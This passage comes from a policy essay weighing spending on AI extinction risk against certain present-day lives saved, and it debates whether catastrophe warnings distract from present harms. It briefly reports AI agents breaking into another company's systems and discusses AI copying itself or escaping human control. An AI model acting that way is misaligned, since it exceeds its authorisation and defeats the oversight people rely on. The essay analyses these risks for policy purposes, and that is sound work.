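These figures are high enough to matter in a comparison with Programme A, although they do not measure the risk of extinction. A programme that removed one hundredth of the 0.08% risk would prevent at least 6,400 expected deaths, because each such catastrophe would kill more than 800 million people. The table also shows that part of the uncertainty is about how fast AI will advance, which officials can monitor. Panel members had already raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months before spring 2026, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

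### Present and future AI risks on one scale

The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated 24 AI risks, from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI with dangerous capabilities. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They answered in September 2025, then read one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own in two further rounds. They rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

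The average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic if governments and companies carried on as they were. Dangerous capabilities had the highest estimate, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. In the scenario with cost-effective countermeasures, both estimates fell to 12%, the same as for environmental harm, and the estimate for inequality and unemployment was 11%. No risk fell below 5% in either scenario.

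Officials cannot use any of these percentages as p in the formula for Programme B. The study counted a harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy. At $10 million per life, a million deaths amount to $10 trillion, 100 times the financial threshold, so two risks with the same rating could be very different in size. The researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. In tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths, estimates of the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

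The participants were specialists in AI risk, who may worry about it more than other experts do, and the researchers had not selected them for accurate forecasting. The study also did not assess how well any particular countermeasure would work. It can help a government decide which dangers to investigate, but not how much to spend on each.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) also points out that nobody can assign a probability to an AI disaster that nobody has thought of, and there may be many such disasters. It suggests that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. Under a government programme, they estimate their losses from specific attacks, such as a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

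Insurers can estimate the losses from an attack because they know which buildings they cover, but they would find it much harder to estimate how often such an attack will happen. The frequency of AI disasters would be similarly hard to estimate. But an analyst who relies only on past events in effect gives every new kind of disaster a probability of zero, and writing scenarios at least corrects that.

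### Acting on a number nobody can justify

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government owes people an explanation when it acts on a forecast, especially if the action imposes heavy burdens that fall on some people more than others. A government that bans the open release of AI models, for example, needs to give reasons to the companies and researchers who lose by it. They say the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

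This principle is a stronger reason to rule out restrictions than to rule out spending. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) contrasts requiring licences to develop certain AI models, which limits freedom, with funding defences against AI risks. Programme B only spends money, so Narayanan and Kapoor would have less reason to object to it, but the people Programme A would have saved are also owed an explanation.

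The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) argues that a restriction needs a stronger justification if it anticipates harm that nobody has demonstrated, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm or bypasses the normal process of lawmaking. It does not reject every precautionary restriction. As a warning, it cites the US government's past restrictions on exporting encryption software, which the government imposed because it feared that criminals would use the software. Courts and later administrations lifted the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

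The AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to advance much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor do, objects in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the two apply their standard unevenly. It notes that the pair want governments to prepare for AI eroding social trust, although no precise model can estimate the probability of that. Reasonable people also disagree about what governments should do about discrimination. If officials could act only on well-grounded probabilities and uncontroversial beliefs, they would have to abandon some policies on present harms too.

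In an essay for AI as Normal Technology written after Jacob Coxon's resignation in 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor accept expected-harm calculations for biological risks but still reject them for extinction by AI. They credit effective altruists, people who try to do the most good with their money and careers, with championing pandemic preparedness. A 2019 report warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that most countries could prepare adequately for $1 to $2 per person a year.

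That comes to between $8 billion and $16 billion for the whole world. Suppose such a pandemic has a 1% chance each year and preparation would prevent a tenth of the deaths. At 65 million deaths per pandemic, the money would prevent 65,000 expected deaths a year, for between $120,000 and $250,000 each. This calculation is far easier to defend than one about AI because respiratory pandemics have happened before. But an engineered pandemic that killed billions would be unprecedented in scale, so an estimate of its probability would depend much more on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction is therefore clearer for ordinary pandemics than for those that could threaten civilization.

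Defenders of forecasting reply that officials who refuse to state a probability still act on one. An official who compares programmes by expected deaths and rejects Programme B must think that the risk, multiplied by the share the programme removes, is below 1 in 8 million. Calling a danger "negligible" also expresses a probability, but less clearly than a number would. This reply is persuasive against someone who claims to have no view of the odds. It does not make any estimate more reliable, and it is weak against an official who funds Programme A for another reason, such as the claims of identified patients.

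Narayanan and Kapoor write in the 2024 essay that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader objected in a comment that this claim is uncertain too, since if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about what would raise it. The reader accepts their advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but adds that the policies should also help if it is high.

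The AI Futures Project makes a related point, that being very unsure about a danger is different from knowing that it is small. Its example is from 3 March 2020, when some people saw COVID-19 spreading exponentially in China and expected a pandemic. Others thought this relied on too many unproven assumptions, including that the virus would spread equally well elsewhere, and treated their uncertainty as a reason to expect that little would happen. One correct alarm does not show how often alarms are correct, and the project itself mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, but its narrower point about uncertainty holds.

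### Adjusting an estimate that has little support

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, proposed in 2011 that people should treat a calculated benefit as one piece of evidence. They should combine it with their *prior*, which is what they already expected from programmes of that kind, and the weaker the calculation, the closer they should stay to the prior. In the simplest version:

Adjusted estimate = prior + w × (calculation − prior)

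w = s² / (s² + e²)

Here s measures how much the true benefits of similar programmes vary, and e is the typical error in the calculation.

Suppose programmes at this price prevent 500 deaths on average, with a standard deviation, s, also equal to 500. If the estimate of 1,000 for Programme A has a typical error of 100, its weight, w, is 0.96 and the adjusted estimate is about 980 deaths. The estimate of 800,000 for Programme B might easily be wrong by 800,000. Its weight is then about 0.0000004, so the adjusted estimate stays at about 500, below Programme A's. A larger initial estimate for Programme B would not change this ranking if its likely error grew in proportion.

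The result depends heavily on the prior. A bell-curve prior centred on 500 with that spread almost rules out a programme that prevents 5,000 deaths, before anyone has looked at the evidence. Tengs and colleagues found that real programmes differ far more than this curve implies.

Officials could instead measure the differences in factors of ten. Suppose the true benefits of programmes typically differ from 500 by a factor of 10 in either direction, and the calculation for Programme B is typically wrong by a factor of 100. Applying the same formula to the logarithms gives a w of 0.2. The middle estimate for Programme B is about 2,200 deaths prevented, and the average is about 18,000 because a few very large successes pull it up. Programme B again comes out ahead, though with about a fortieth of its original benefit. Karnofsky's adjustment is a good reason to distrust the 800,000, but it favours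 Programme A only if officials were already nearly certain that no programme could be that good.

### Planning for the worst

Some decision rules do not need a single probability. Under *maximin*, people choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Economists have adapted this rule for people who can give a range of probabilities, such as officials who might think the ten-year risk of extinction is between 1 in 10 million and 10%. They have also proposed choosing the option that people would regret least in the worst case.

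| Rule | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the least bad of the worst outcomes | A, barely | Everyone may die under either programme, but under A, 1,000 people live a little longer first |
| Minimize expected deaths at the most pessimistic probability | B | At a 10% risk, B prevents 8 million expected deaths |
| The same, if B may turn out to have no effect | A | At worst B prevents nothing, while A still saves 1,000 |
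| Minimize the largest possible regret | B | Choosing A could forgo almost 8 million expected deaths prevented, while choosing B could forgo at most 1,000 |

In the first and third rows, planning for the worst does not give priority to preventing extinction. Programme B lowers the chance of the worst outcome without ruling it out, so a rule based only on how bad that outcome is assigns no value to the reduction. In the second and fourth rows, the choice depends on the highest probability that officials are willing to consider. If they were convinced that the risk could not exceed 1 in 100,000, both rules would favour Programme A. Officials therefore no longer have to pick a single probability, but they still have to decide which ones to take seriously.

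### Precaution when both choices carry risks

The *precautionary principle* is a family of rules that allow or require protective action before there is scientific proof of a serious harm. Several countries have written versions of it into law. A weak version forbids governments from using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay. A strong version requires them to block an activity until its supporters show that it is safe.

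The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong version leaves governments with no permissible option, because restrictions can cause serious harm too. A ban on a drug might protect some patients from side effects while others die for lack of treatment. Slowing AI down could likewise cost lives. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts that rapid progress could bring over a million fewer deaths from certain diseases and raise life expectancy by ten years. If these gains were delayed, people who would have survived might die. Applying the principle only to the dangers of AI would favour the people AI might harm over those who might be harmed by doing without it.

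Programmes A and B are both protective, so the weak version does not favour either. It only stops officials from rejecting Programme B just because nobody has proved that extinction is possible. The strong version rules out both programmes, because it forbids leaving a serious danger unaddressed and each programme does so.

Sunstein defends a narrower principle for catastrophes. When officials cannot assign probabilities to the worst outcomes, they may try to eliminate the very worst, provided this does not cost too much or create dangers of a similar size. In a 2023 paper that Carpenter and colleagues discuss, he also argues that regulators must expect some uncertainty of this kind to persist.

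This principle gives some support to Programme B, but the programme would leave 99% of the extinction risk in place. The principle would much better support a programme that removed the whole danger. Officials also need some evidence that the worst outcome is realistic. Otherwise, as in Pascal's mugging, they would have to act on any claim of a large enough catastrophe, however implausible. And to decide whether Programme B justifies 1,000 deaths, they need at least a rough idea of how much danger it removes. The principle is easiest to apply when protection requires little sacrifice, but in those cases even a tiny probability of catastrophe would be enough for a direct comparison to favour protection.

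### Policies that help whatever the risk is

Officials can also look for *robust* policies, which do reasonably well across the range of plausible probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Programme A passes this test because it saves 1,000 people whatever the risk of extinction, whereas Programme B achieves almost nothing if the risk is close to zero.

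But a government might be able to redesign Programme B. Suppose a new version spends part of the money on disease monitoring that is certain to prevent 600 ordinary deaths, but removes only half as much extinction risk. If the risk is 1%, the new version prevents about 400,600 expected deaths, about half as many as the original. If the risk is zero, it still prevents 600. It beats Programme A whenever the risk is above 1 in 100,000. Officials would give up some benefit if the risk is high, but waste much less if it is low.

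Disaster managers often reason this way. Juliette Kayyem, a specialist in emergency management, said at a discussion described in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* that they should assume bad events will happen and judge themselves by how much harm they avoid. By that standard, they have done well if 4,000 people die instead of 100,000. This kind of preparation requires less knowledge of what will cause a disaster, but it works only if some people survive to recover.

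Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach *resilience*. They recommend early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, reporting of AI incidents and more technical expertise in government, which should be useful whether or not AI becomes superintelligent. The AI Futures Project supports many of the same measures. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and co-authors from both camps agreed that AI should not control critical systems on its own, that outsiders should audit AI developers and that nobody should let AI improve itself without monitoring.

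Governments have nevertheless been slow to adopt such measures. Kapoor and Narayanan blame this partly on the number of agencies and legislators who have to cooperate, which makes a single order to an AI company look more attractive. The measures may also be too weak. If superintelligent AI were likely to kill everyone within a decade, better incident reports would probably not prevent it.

The most disputed questions may have no robust policy. Narayanan and Kapoor favour the open release of AI models because it spreads defensive tools and prevents a few companies from controlling the technology. They acknowledge that it could also make a superintelligent system harder to contain. Restricting access would have the opposite effects. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously allow open models for now and be ready to change course, whereas the AI Futures Project would give much more weight to the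 possibility of catastrophe in such conflicts. Officials who have to choose between these two positions have to judge how likely superintelligence is, even if the evidence is poor.

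## Whether concern about catastrophe reduces concern about present harms

Many critics of AI warnings dispute the forecasts and also argue that talk of extinction does damage now, because it takes attention, money and legislative time away from people AI already harms. If this *distraction claim* is true, even a sincere warning about a real danger does some harm.

### Attention, money and legislative time

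In 2023 three Montreal academics and a Google vice president explained in the magazine Noema how the distraction could happen. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, points out that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose among them. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a whole society can end up focusing on one subject. If that subject is extinction, regulators may have less time for surveillance, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers. They may also write rules poorly suited to those problems. For example, limits on the open release of AI models might help prevent a system from escaping human control, but could make it harder to promote transparency or break up monopolies.

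Richards and colleagues object to making extinction risk a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war, but they do not want research on it to stop. They concede that talk of rogue AI can draw policymakers towards AI safety.

The claim that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms is hard to test because it depends on what would have happened without the warnings. Suppose a newspaper runs 10 articles a month about biased algorithms. After a famous scientist warns of extinction, it runs 12 about bias and 20 about extinction. Bias now gets a much smaller share of the paper's AI coverage but more articles than before. If the paper would have run 15 articles about bias anyway, because companies were using more AI, the warning reduced the number by three, but if it would have stayed at 10, the warning increased it by two.

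A new concern also affects attention, money and legislative time differently. People can read more about extinction and less about sport without reading less about bias. A foundation with a fixed AI budget has to drop one project to fund another, but a donor who cares only about extinction might otherwise have funded asteroid tracking. A parliament has a fixed number of sitting days to divide among bills. The public's continued concern about bias is therefore weak evidence of whether foundations fund work on it or legislators vote on it.

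### When one worry displaces another

In 2021 the economist Daron Acemoglu urged people to worry about the harms of existing AI instead of superintelligence. Scott Alexander replied in the Astral Codex Ten post *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* that hardly anyone reasons this way about other subjects. He thought people don't cite police fabrication of evidence as a reason to stop worrying about police brutality, the civil war in Ethiopia as a reason to dismiss nuclear war, or current pneumonia deaths as a reason to dismiss pandemic preparedness. The last two examples closely resemble the AI case because each pairs a speculative catastrophe with a smaller present harm.

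Alexander uses two terms from economics, calling worries *complements* if more of one produces more of the other and *substitutes* if it produces less. Stories about police brutality probably make people more willing to believe stories about fabricated evidence, so those two worries are complements. Most unrelated worries barely affect each other. Alexander finds it suspicious that worries about near-term and long-term AI risk should be almost the only substitutes anyone can name.

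He accepts that the inference can hold for money when one organization funds both purposes from one budget. A disability charity, for example, may have to choose between researching cures and supporting people who are disabled now. But he doubts that this describes AI. Much of the money for preventing extinction came from donors such as the Long-Term Future Fund, which would probably otherwise have given it to work on preventing nuclear war or pandemics, not to work on algorithmic bias.

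Some of his readers at Astral Codex Ten thought that people make such arguments all the time. One recalled articles from early 2020 that told people to worry about flu instead of COVID-19, which then had a few thousand cases. Another wrote that Britain's focus on COVID-19 had led people to put off having lumps examined until it was too late. A third pointed out that when the US Senate debates one bill, it has less time for others, whereas philosophy students talking late at night can worry about as many things as they like. Someone else added that displacement matters only if the new subject takes up a large share of total attention.

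Together, these replies answer the question better than Acemoglu's article did. One worry displaces another when both depend on a resource that the people in charge cannot easily expand, and when the newer one takes up enough of it to matter. A committee with 20 days for hearings still has 19 for present harms if it uses one on extinction, but only five if it uses 15. This also explains why Alexander's examples sound absurd, since they concern public worry in general, which no one allocates.

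Another reader suggested that talk of superintelligence sounds so silly that it discredits all concern about AI. That could hurt people who work on present harms even if it took no time or money away from them. This worry was more plausible in 2021 than after the break-ins of 2026.

Brauner and Chan (2023), AI researchers who helped organize the 2023 extinction statement, argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that concern about catastrophe and concern about present harms are complements. They trace both kinds of harm to the same causes. Developers don't know how to make AI systems reliably do what they intend, and competition pushes companies to release products without enough checks. For example, an American health system used an algorithm to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but the algorithm measured need by past spending. Because less money had been spent on Black patients,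 it underestimated their need. Brauner and Chan fear that a far more capable system with a similarly mistaken goal could escape human control.

Brauner and Chan recommend independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, public control over computing power, and more funding for safety and for research on AI's social effects. An audit could expose both a biased face-recognition system and a model that copies itself. But problems with a common cause can need different remedies. The health system, for example, had to replace a bad measure of need, and monitoring data centres would not have helped. Brauner and Chan acknowledge that work on present harms and work on extinction risk sometimes differ.

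### What happens to people's opinions

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three experiments with 10,800 people. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group's stories were all about AI as a threat to humanity, another's were about its immediate harms, and the third's were about its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across groups.

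Hoes and Gilardi ran all three experiments in 2024. In February they asked participants what harms AI was capable of causing. They then realized that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in May they asked about each separately. In June they asked all three questions. The table gives the average change among people who read about existential risk, compared with the control group. Capability is on a five-point scale, and likelihood and impact are on ten-point scales.

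| Rating | February (3,000 Americans) | May (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | June (4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, which makes some chance findings likely. After they corrected for this, only the two February results and the +0.25 in June remained statistically significant. The headlines clearly made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, and in February they also increased concern about immediate harms. Every group in the June experiment thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

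The fall of 0.42 in May, about 5% of the scale's range, is the only result that supports the distraction claim, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The June experiment was larger, and each participant rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. It showed no such fall. But only the May experiment included British participants, so the June result does not rule out an effect in Britain.

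The ratings also did not require trade-offs. Participants could score every danger higher, whereas a minister who gives one programme more money may have to cut another. Moreover, reading five headlines once differs greatly from following months of coverage. The blog post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* overstates the evidence when it treats the experiments as disproving the distraction claim. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more cautiously that the experiments count against distraction in individual minds but leave open what happens to funding and regulators' agendas. For example, a senator could stay just as worried about biased algorithms and still spend a committee's only free week on extinction risk.

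Psychologists have studied a similar idea, the *finite pool of worry*, in other fields. Elke Weber, who popularized the phrase, cited a study of Argentine farmers whose concern about political risks fell as their concern about the climate rose. COVID-19 provided a much larger test. Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found little sign that the pandemic had made them less concerned about climate change.

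Sisco and colleagues (2023) measured worry and attention separately, using surveys in the United States, Italy and China together with millions of Twitter posts. They found that worry about the pandemic did not reduce worry about the climate, and the two tended to go together. But when attention to the pandemic rose, attention to climate change fell. People can evidently stay worried about a problem while talking about it less. This is a reason to test the distraction claim by measuring news coverage and hearings as well as opinions, since politicians may respond more to what people discuss than to what they tell pollsters.

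### What happens to laws and grants

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) looked for such effects outside surveys. It divides the distraction claim into four alleged consequences of talking about extinction: more investment in AI, more influence for technology executives, companies steering public debate towards the future, and politicians legislating for future systems. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk.

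They find little support for any of these. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this better than warnings about catastrophe do. AI executives already had influence, as do executives in the oil and tobacco industries, who usually play down dangers. Google's chief executive called biased images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline, which it would probably not have done if it wanted people to look only at the future. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

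The California example is weaker evidence than it looks. Governor Newsom's veto shows that he did not put catastrophe first, but the legislature had already spent time passing the bill. A better test would be whether bills on present harms failed in the same session because legislators ran out of time. Swoboda and colleagues do not make that comparison, but they accept that some trade-offs are likely because measures such as removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction.

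Swoboda and colleagues also draw on an analysis by Grunewald, who in 2023 gathered five kinds of evidence about the months after extinction became a prominent subject:

- **Policy.** President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. The British government's AI summit in November leaned the other way, with three of its four discussions of risks devoted to subjects related to extinction.
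- **Searches.** Google searches for most critics of present harms, and for their organizations, held steady or increased. In a simple statistical model that allowed for general interest in AI, interest in extinction went with slightly fewer searches about copyright but more for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI.
- **Followers.** Prominent critics gained followers on Twitter at least as fast as before.
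- **Grants.** In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year as its 2021 grant.
- **Environmental policy.** Rich countries reduced air pollution and then turned to climate change, and poorer countries did not forget about polluted air.

This evidence makes it very unlikely that support for work on present harms suddenly collapsed. But ChatGPT was raising interest in all AI topics at the same time, which could have hidden a smaller loss. As with the newspaper, the numbers could have grown and still been lower than they would have been without the warnings. Foundations also take months to approve a grant, so the 2023 awards may reflect earlier priorities.

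Grunewald came to think that the size of the risks mattered more than whether concern about catastrophe distracts from present harms. Someone who considers extinction by AI impossible will regard any attention to it as wasted, while someone who puts the risk at 10% will accept a lot of distraction. Direct comparison takes the same approach, counting distraction as a harm to be weighed against the reduction in risk. Suppose a campaign against extinction takes money from a health programme and 100 more people die, but it also lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 million. With 8 billion people alive, the campaign prevents 800 expected deaths and is worthwhile. If it lowers the risk by only 1 in 100 million, it prevents 80 and does more harm than good.

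The question still matters in practice to people who cannot agree on the risk of extinction. They can support both spending to prevent extinction and work on bias without settling their disagreement, but only if the two don't draw on the same budget.

### When present emergencies displace preparation

Competition for attention can also favour present harms. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared American election results with federal spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster, but not for spending on preparation. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparation avoided about $15 of later damage.

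Voters may reward disaster relief more than prevention because people who receive relief know that the government helped them, while people whose homes stay dry rarely know that a flood defence protected them. Floods and storms at least recur often enough for voters to learn from them. Politicians have even less to gain from preventing a catastrophe that has never happened, because almost nobody would notice that they had succeeded.

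Pandemic preparedness is the clearest example. The 2019 warning of a deadly respiratory pathogen was one of many. According to AI as Normal Technology, at least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and governments never carried out most of them. Even after COVID-19, governments funded only a fraction of what was needed. Narayanan and Kapoor, who write the newsletter, think the root cause is that voters reward relief rather than preparation.

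This does not prove that present harms took the money, because a lack of political reward or ministerial attention explains the failure better than a lack of funds. At the $1 to $2 per person estimated in 2019, a country of 70 million people would have needed only $70 million to $140 million a year, which most rich countries could easily afford. The failure does undermine the assumption that speculative dangers usually get more attention than present harms, since most governments did little until people were dying, even though experts had described the danger and estimated the cost of the remedy.

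### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Events in the autumn of 2026 seemed to show the reverse. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a post that warned of extinction. The post drew more than 150 million views, including some from legislators who had largely avoided the subject of regulating AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026). Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that the post prompted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the heads of other AI companies to call for a slowdown.

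Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, and the public had hardly noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor say the break-ins received orders of magnitude less coverage than the resignation, which they see as a sign that the media favour stories about extinction over better-grounded dangers. Hacks are in the news every day, and this one did no known harm to ordinary people, whereas people easily feel strongly about extinction. The post also revealed that AI executives who feared a catastrophe were carrying on regardless, and safety researchers were eager to spread the story. Even so, only about half a percent of Americans name AI or computer technology as the most important issue in Gallup polls, although many say they are concerned about AI when pollsters ask.

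The contrast in coverage is weak evidence of distraction. The break-ins had attracted little notice before Coxon resigned, so the resignation cannot have taken much attention away from them. It may have brought them some. Texas Public Radio describes the break-ins in its guide to the debate that followed the resignation, and the Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* likens Coxon to someone putting a match to a pile of worrying developments that had not caught the world's attention by themselves. In Alexander's terms, the extinction warning and the security incidents look more like complements than substitutes. The warning may still have displaced news about deepfakes or hiring algorithms. Counting articles on those topics before and after 8 September would help to show whether it did.

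The response also surprised people who had studied how to talk about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) had reported that extinction warnings did not produce lasting public mobilization, but that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern. Coxon's post showed that an extinction warning can attract enormous attention. Three months later, it is too early to know how long the effect will last.

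Marcus makes a different complaint, that a decade of such warnings has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors who hear that the technology could end the world give the companies billions more. If so, the warnings have backfired and increased the concentration of power, which many people count as a present harm. But investment also grew because the products improved and sold well, and Marcus offers no way to separate the two causes.

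Philip Ball, writing in Prospect, is more concerned with who gets a hearing. Coxon was a junior employee whose claims had been familiar since at least 2014, yet most coverage assumed that people who build AI must know best what it will do to the world. Ball blames the industry, which has spent years presenting itself as a source of almost incomprehensible genius. On this account, extinction warnings take authority away from other experts, since a broadcaster who invites an AI engineer to discuss the future of society may leave out someone who studies society.

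Some critics go further and call the warnings a plot to distract people. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that researchers outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed, and Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by leaving. This is strong evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but sincere warnings can take up as much of a legislature's time as cynical ones. The evidence also does not rebut Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that the warnings are sincere but think them mistaken and bad for AI safety.

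How much time concern about catastrophe takes from present harms depends on what legislators would otherwise have done. Those who had ignored AI until Coxon resigned were not about to pass a law against biased lending, so their new interest in extinction did not make such a law less likely and may have made it more likely. Once a legislature has decided to act on AI, the two concerns compete more directly, because the same committee may have to choose between a bill on extinction and a bill on discrimination, unless a single law can serve both aims.

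## Separate budgets, thresholds and legal tests

A government can avoid some of the competition between catastrophic risks and present harms by giving each its own agency, budget or law. People who think a death counts equally whatever its cause can still favour this separation if officials make worse decisions when they compare every danger on one scale each year.

### Why institutions might keep dangers apart

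One reason for separate budgets is that skills take years to build. A government that closes its asteroid-tracking team because another danger looks worse this year cannot quickly reassemble it when the estimates change. A small permanent team lets the government expand the work if the danger proves greater than it seemed.

Estimates of speculative risks can also change faster than governments can change their programmes. Suppose experts put the ten-year risk of extinction at 1% this year, 0.001% next year and 1% again the year after. A government that always minimized expected deaths would fund Programme B, drop it for Programme A, then return to Programme B, and might finish neither.

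Even if the estimates don't change over time, one large error can misdirect the money. Suppose ten programmes would each prevent 1,000 deaths. Analysts' estimates for nine of them are within 20% of the truth, but the estimate for the tenth, which concerns a speculative risk, could be 100 times too high or too low. If it is too high, the tenth programme gets all the money because of the error. A fixed budget for speculative risks limits how much money one bad estimate can move. Officials could instead shrink weakly supported estimates towards a baseline, as Karnofsky proposed, but they would first have to agree on the baseline.

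Separate budgets can also help people who disagree about morality live under the same government. Some taxpayers think identified patients should come first, while others want to prevent as many expected deaths as possible. If each group gets a budget, neither has to persuade the other before the government can act on either group's priorities.

Separate budgets have the drawback shown in the earlier example of the transport and environment ministries. When one budget saves lives far more cheaply than another, a rule against moving money between them reduces the number of lives saved.

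### Worldview diversification

The best-developed scheme of this kind comes from philanthropy. Coefficient Giving, a large American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, practises *worldview diversification*, dividing its money among several incompatible outlooks. Its *Worldview Diversification* lists four. One favours measurable gains in health and income, often for the world's poorest people, another favours preventing unlikely catastrophes, and the other two focus on scientific progress and on animals.

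A worldview in this sense combines beliefs about facts, values and how to handle uncertainty. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification (2016)* shows how much can depend on which worldview a person holds. GiveWell estimated that bed nets saved a year of human life for about $100, while figures from Karnofsky's own organization implied that campaigns against cages gave hens the equivalent of an extra year of life for about one cent. Per dollar, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good as the nets if the two kinds of year are equally valuable, but no good if hens do not suffer in a way that matters.

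Programmes A and B differ almost as sharply. Suppose the ten-year risk of extinction is 1% under one outlook, and under the other there is no real risk to reduce. A funder could pay for either programme in full or for half of each. The last row of the table uses Karnofsky's rough guess that, in some fields, ten times as much money does only twice as much good. If that pattern also holds for smaller changes, half the money does about 81% as much good.

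| How the funder spends the money | Expected deaths prevented if the risk is 1% | Deaths prevented if there is no risk |
|---|---|---|
| All on Programme A | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All on Programme B | 800,000 | 0 |
| Half on each, with benefits proportional to spending | 400,500 | 500 |
| Half on each, with diminishing returns | About 650,000 | About 810 |

If benefits are proportional to spending and the first outlook is right, splitting the money prevents 399,500 fewer expected deaths than giving it all to Programme B. The split saves 500 more people than Programme B alone if that outlook is wrong. Someone who counts expected deaths would accept that trade only if they were nearly certain that the risk was zero, and then they would do better still to put everything into Programme A. Diminishing returns reduce the loss from splitting, but not by enough to justify it at this scale.

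The options in Karnofsky's own example differ less in value than Programmes A and B. Suppose a funder is choosing among ten worldviews, and the best offers five times as much good as each of the others. If all ten are funded equally, the best does five units of good and the others do one each, for a total of 14. Giving all the money to the best multiplies its funding by ten but only doubles the good it does, from five units to ten. Spreading the money therefore does more good, and would continue to do so until the best worldview was nine times as good as each of the others. Karnofsky accepts that the argument fails when one option is better by orders of magnitude, and Programme B prevents 800 times as many expected deaths as Programme A.

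Coefficient Giving relies mainly on a different argument, that worldviews may have no common scale. A contractualist who puts 1,000 identified patients first does not see Programme B's 800,000 expected deaths as a larger quantity of the same thing. On this view, the two columns of the table should not be added or compared. Splitting the budget evenly meets half of each worldview's aims, or about four fifths with diminishing returns.

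Karnofsky supports this with a hypothetical bargain between people with different values, made before they know which of them will be rich. They might promise that whoever gets the fortune will spend some of it on the others' causes. If returns diminish strongly, the rich person's own cause loses at most half of what it would have gained, while the other causes gain far more than they would have had.

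The bargain is a reason to give each outlook a share, but it does not determine how large each share should be. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) examines one rule, which gives each moral theory a share equal to one's confidence in it. Someone 30% confident in a theory would spend 30% of their money as it recommends.

That rule can waste the whole budget. In one case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane is torn between a theory that favours creating more happy people and one that opposes it. She could give half her savings to a fertility programme and half to a contraception programme, but the two would cancel out. Buying bed nets would be better on both theories. They therefore propose that she imagine a representative of each theory negotiating over the whole sum. A government that spent half a budget on speeding up AI and half on slowing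 it down would have the same problem.

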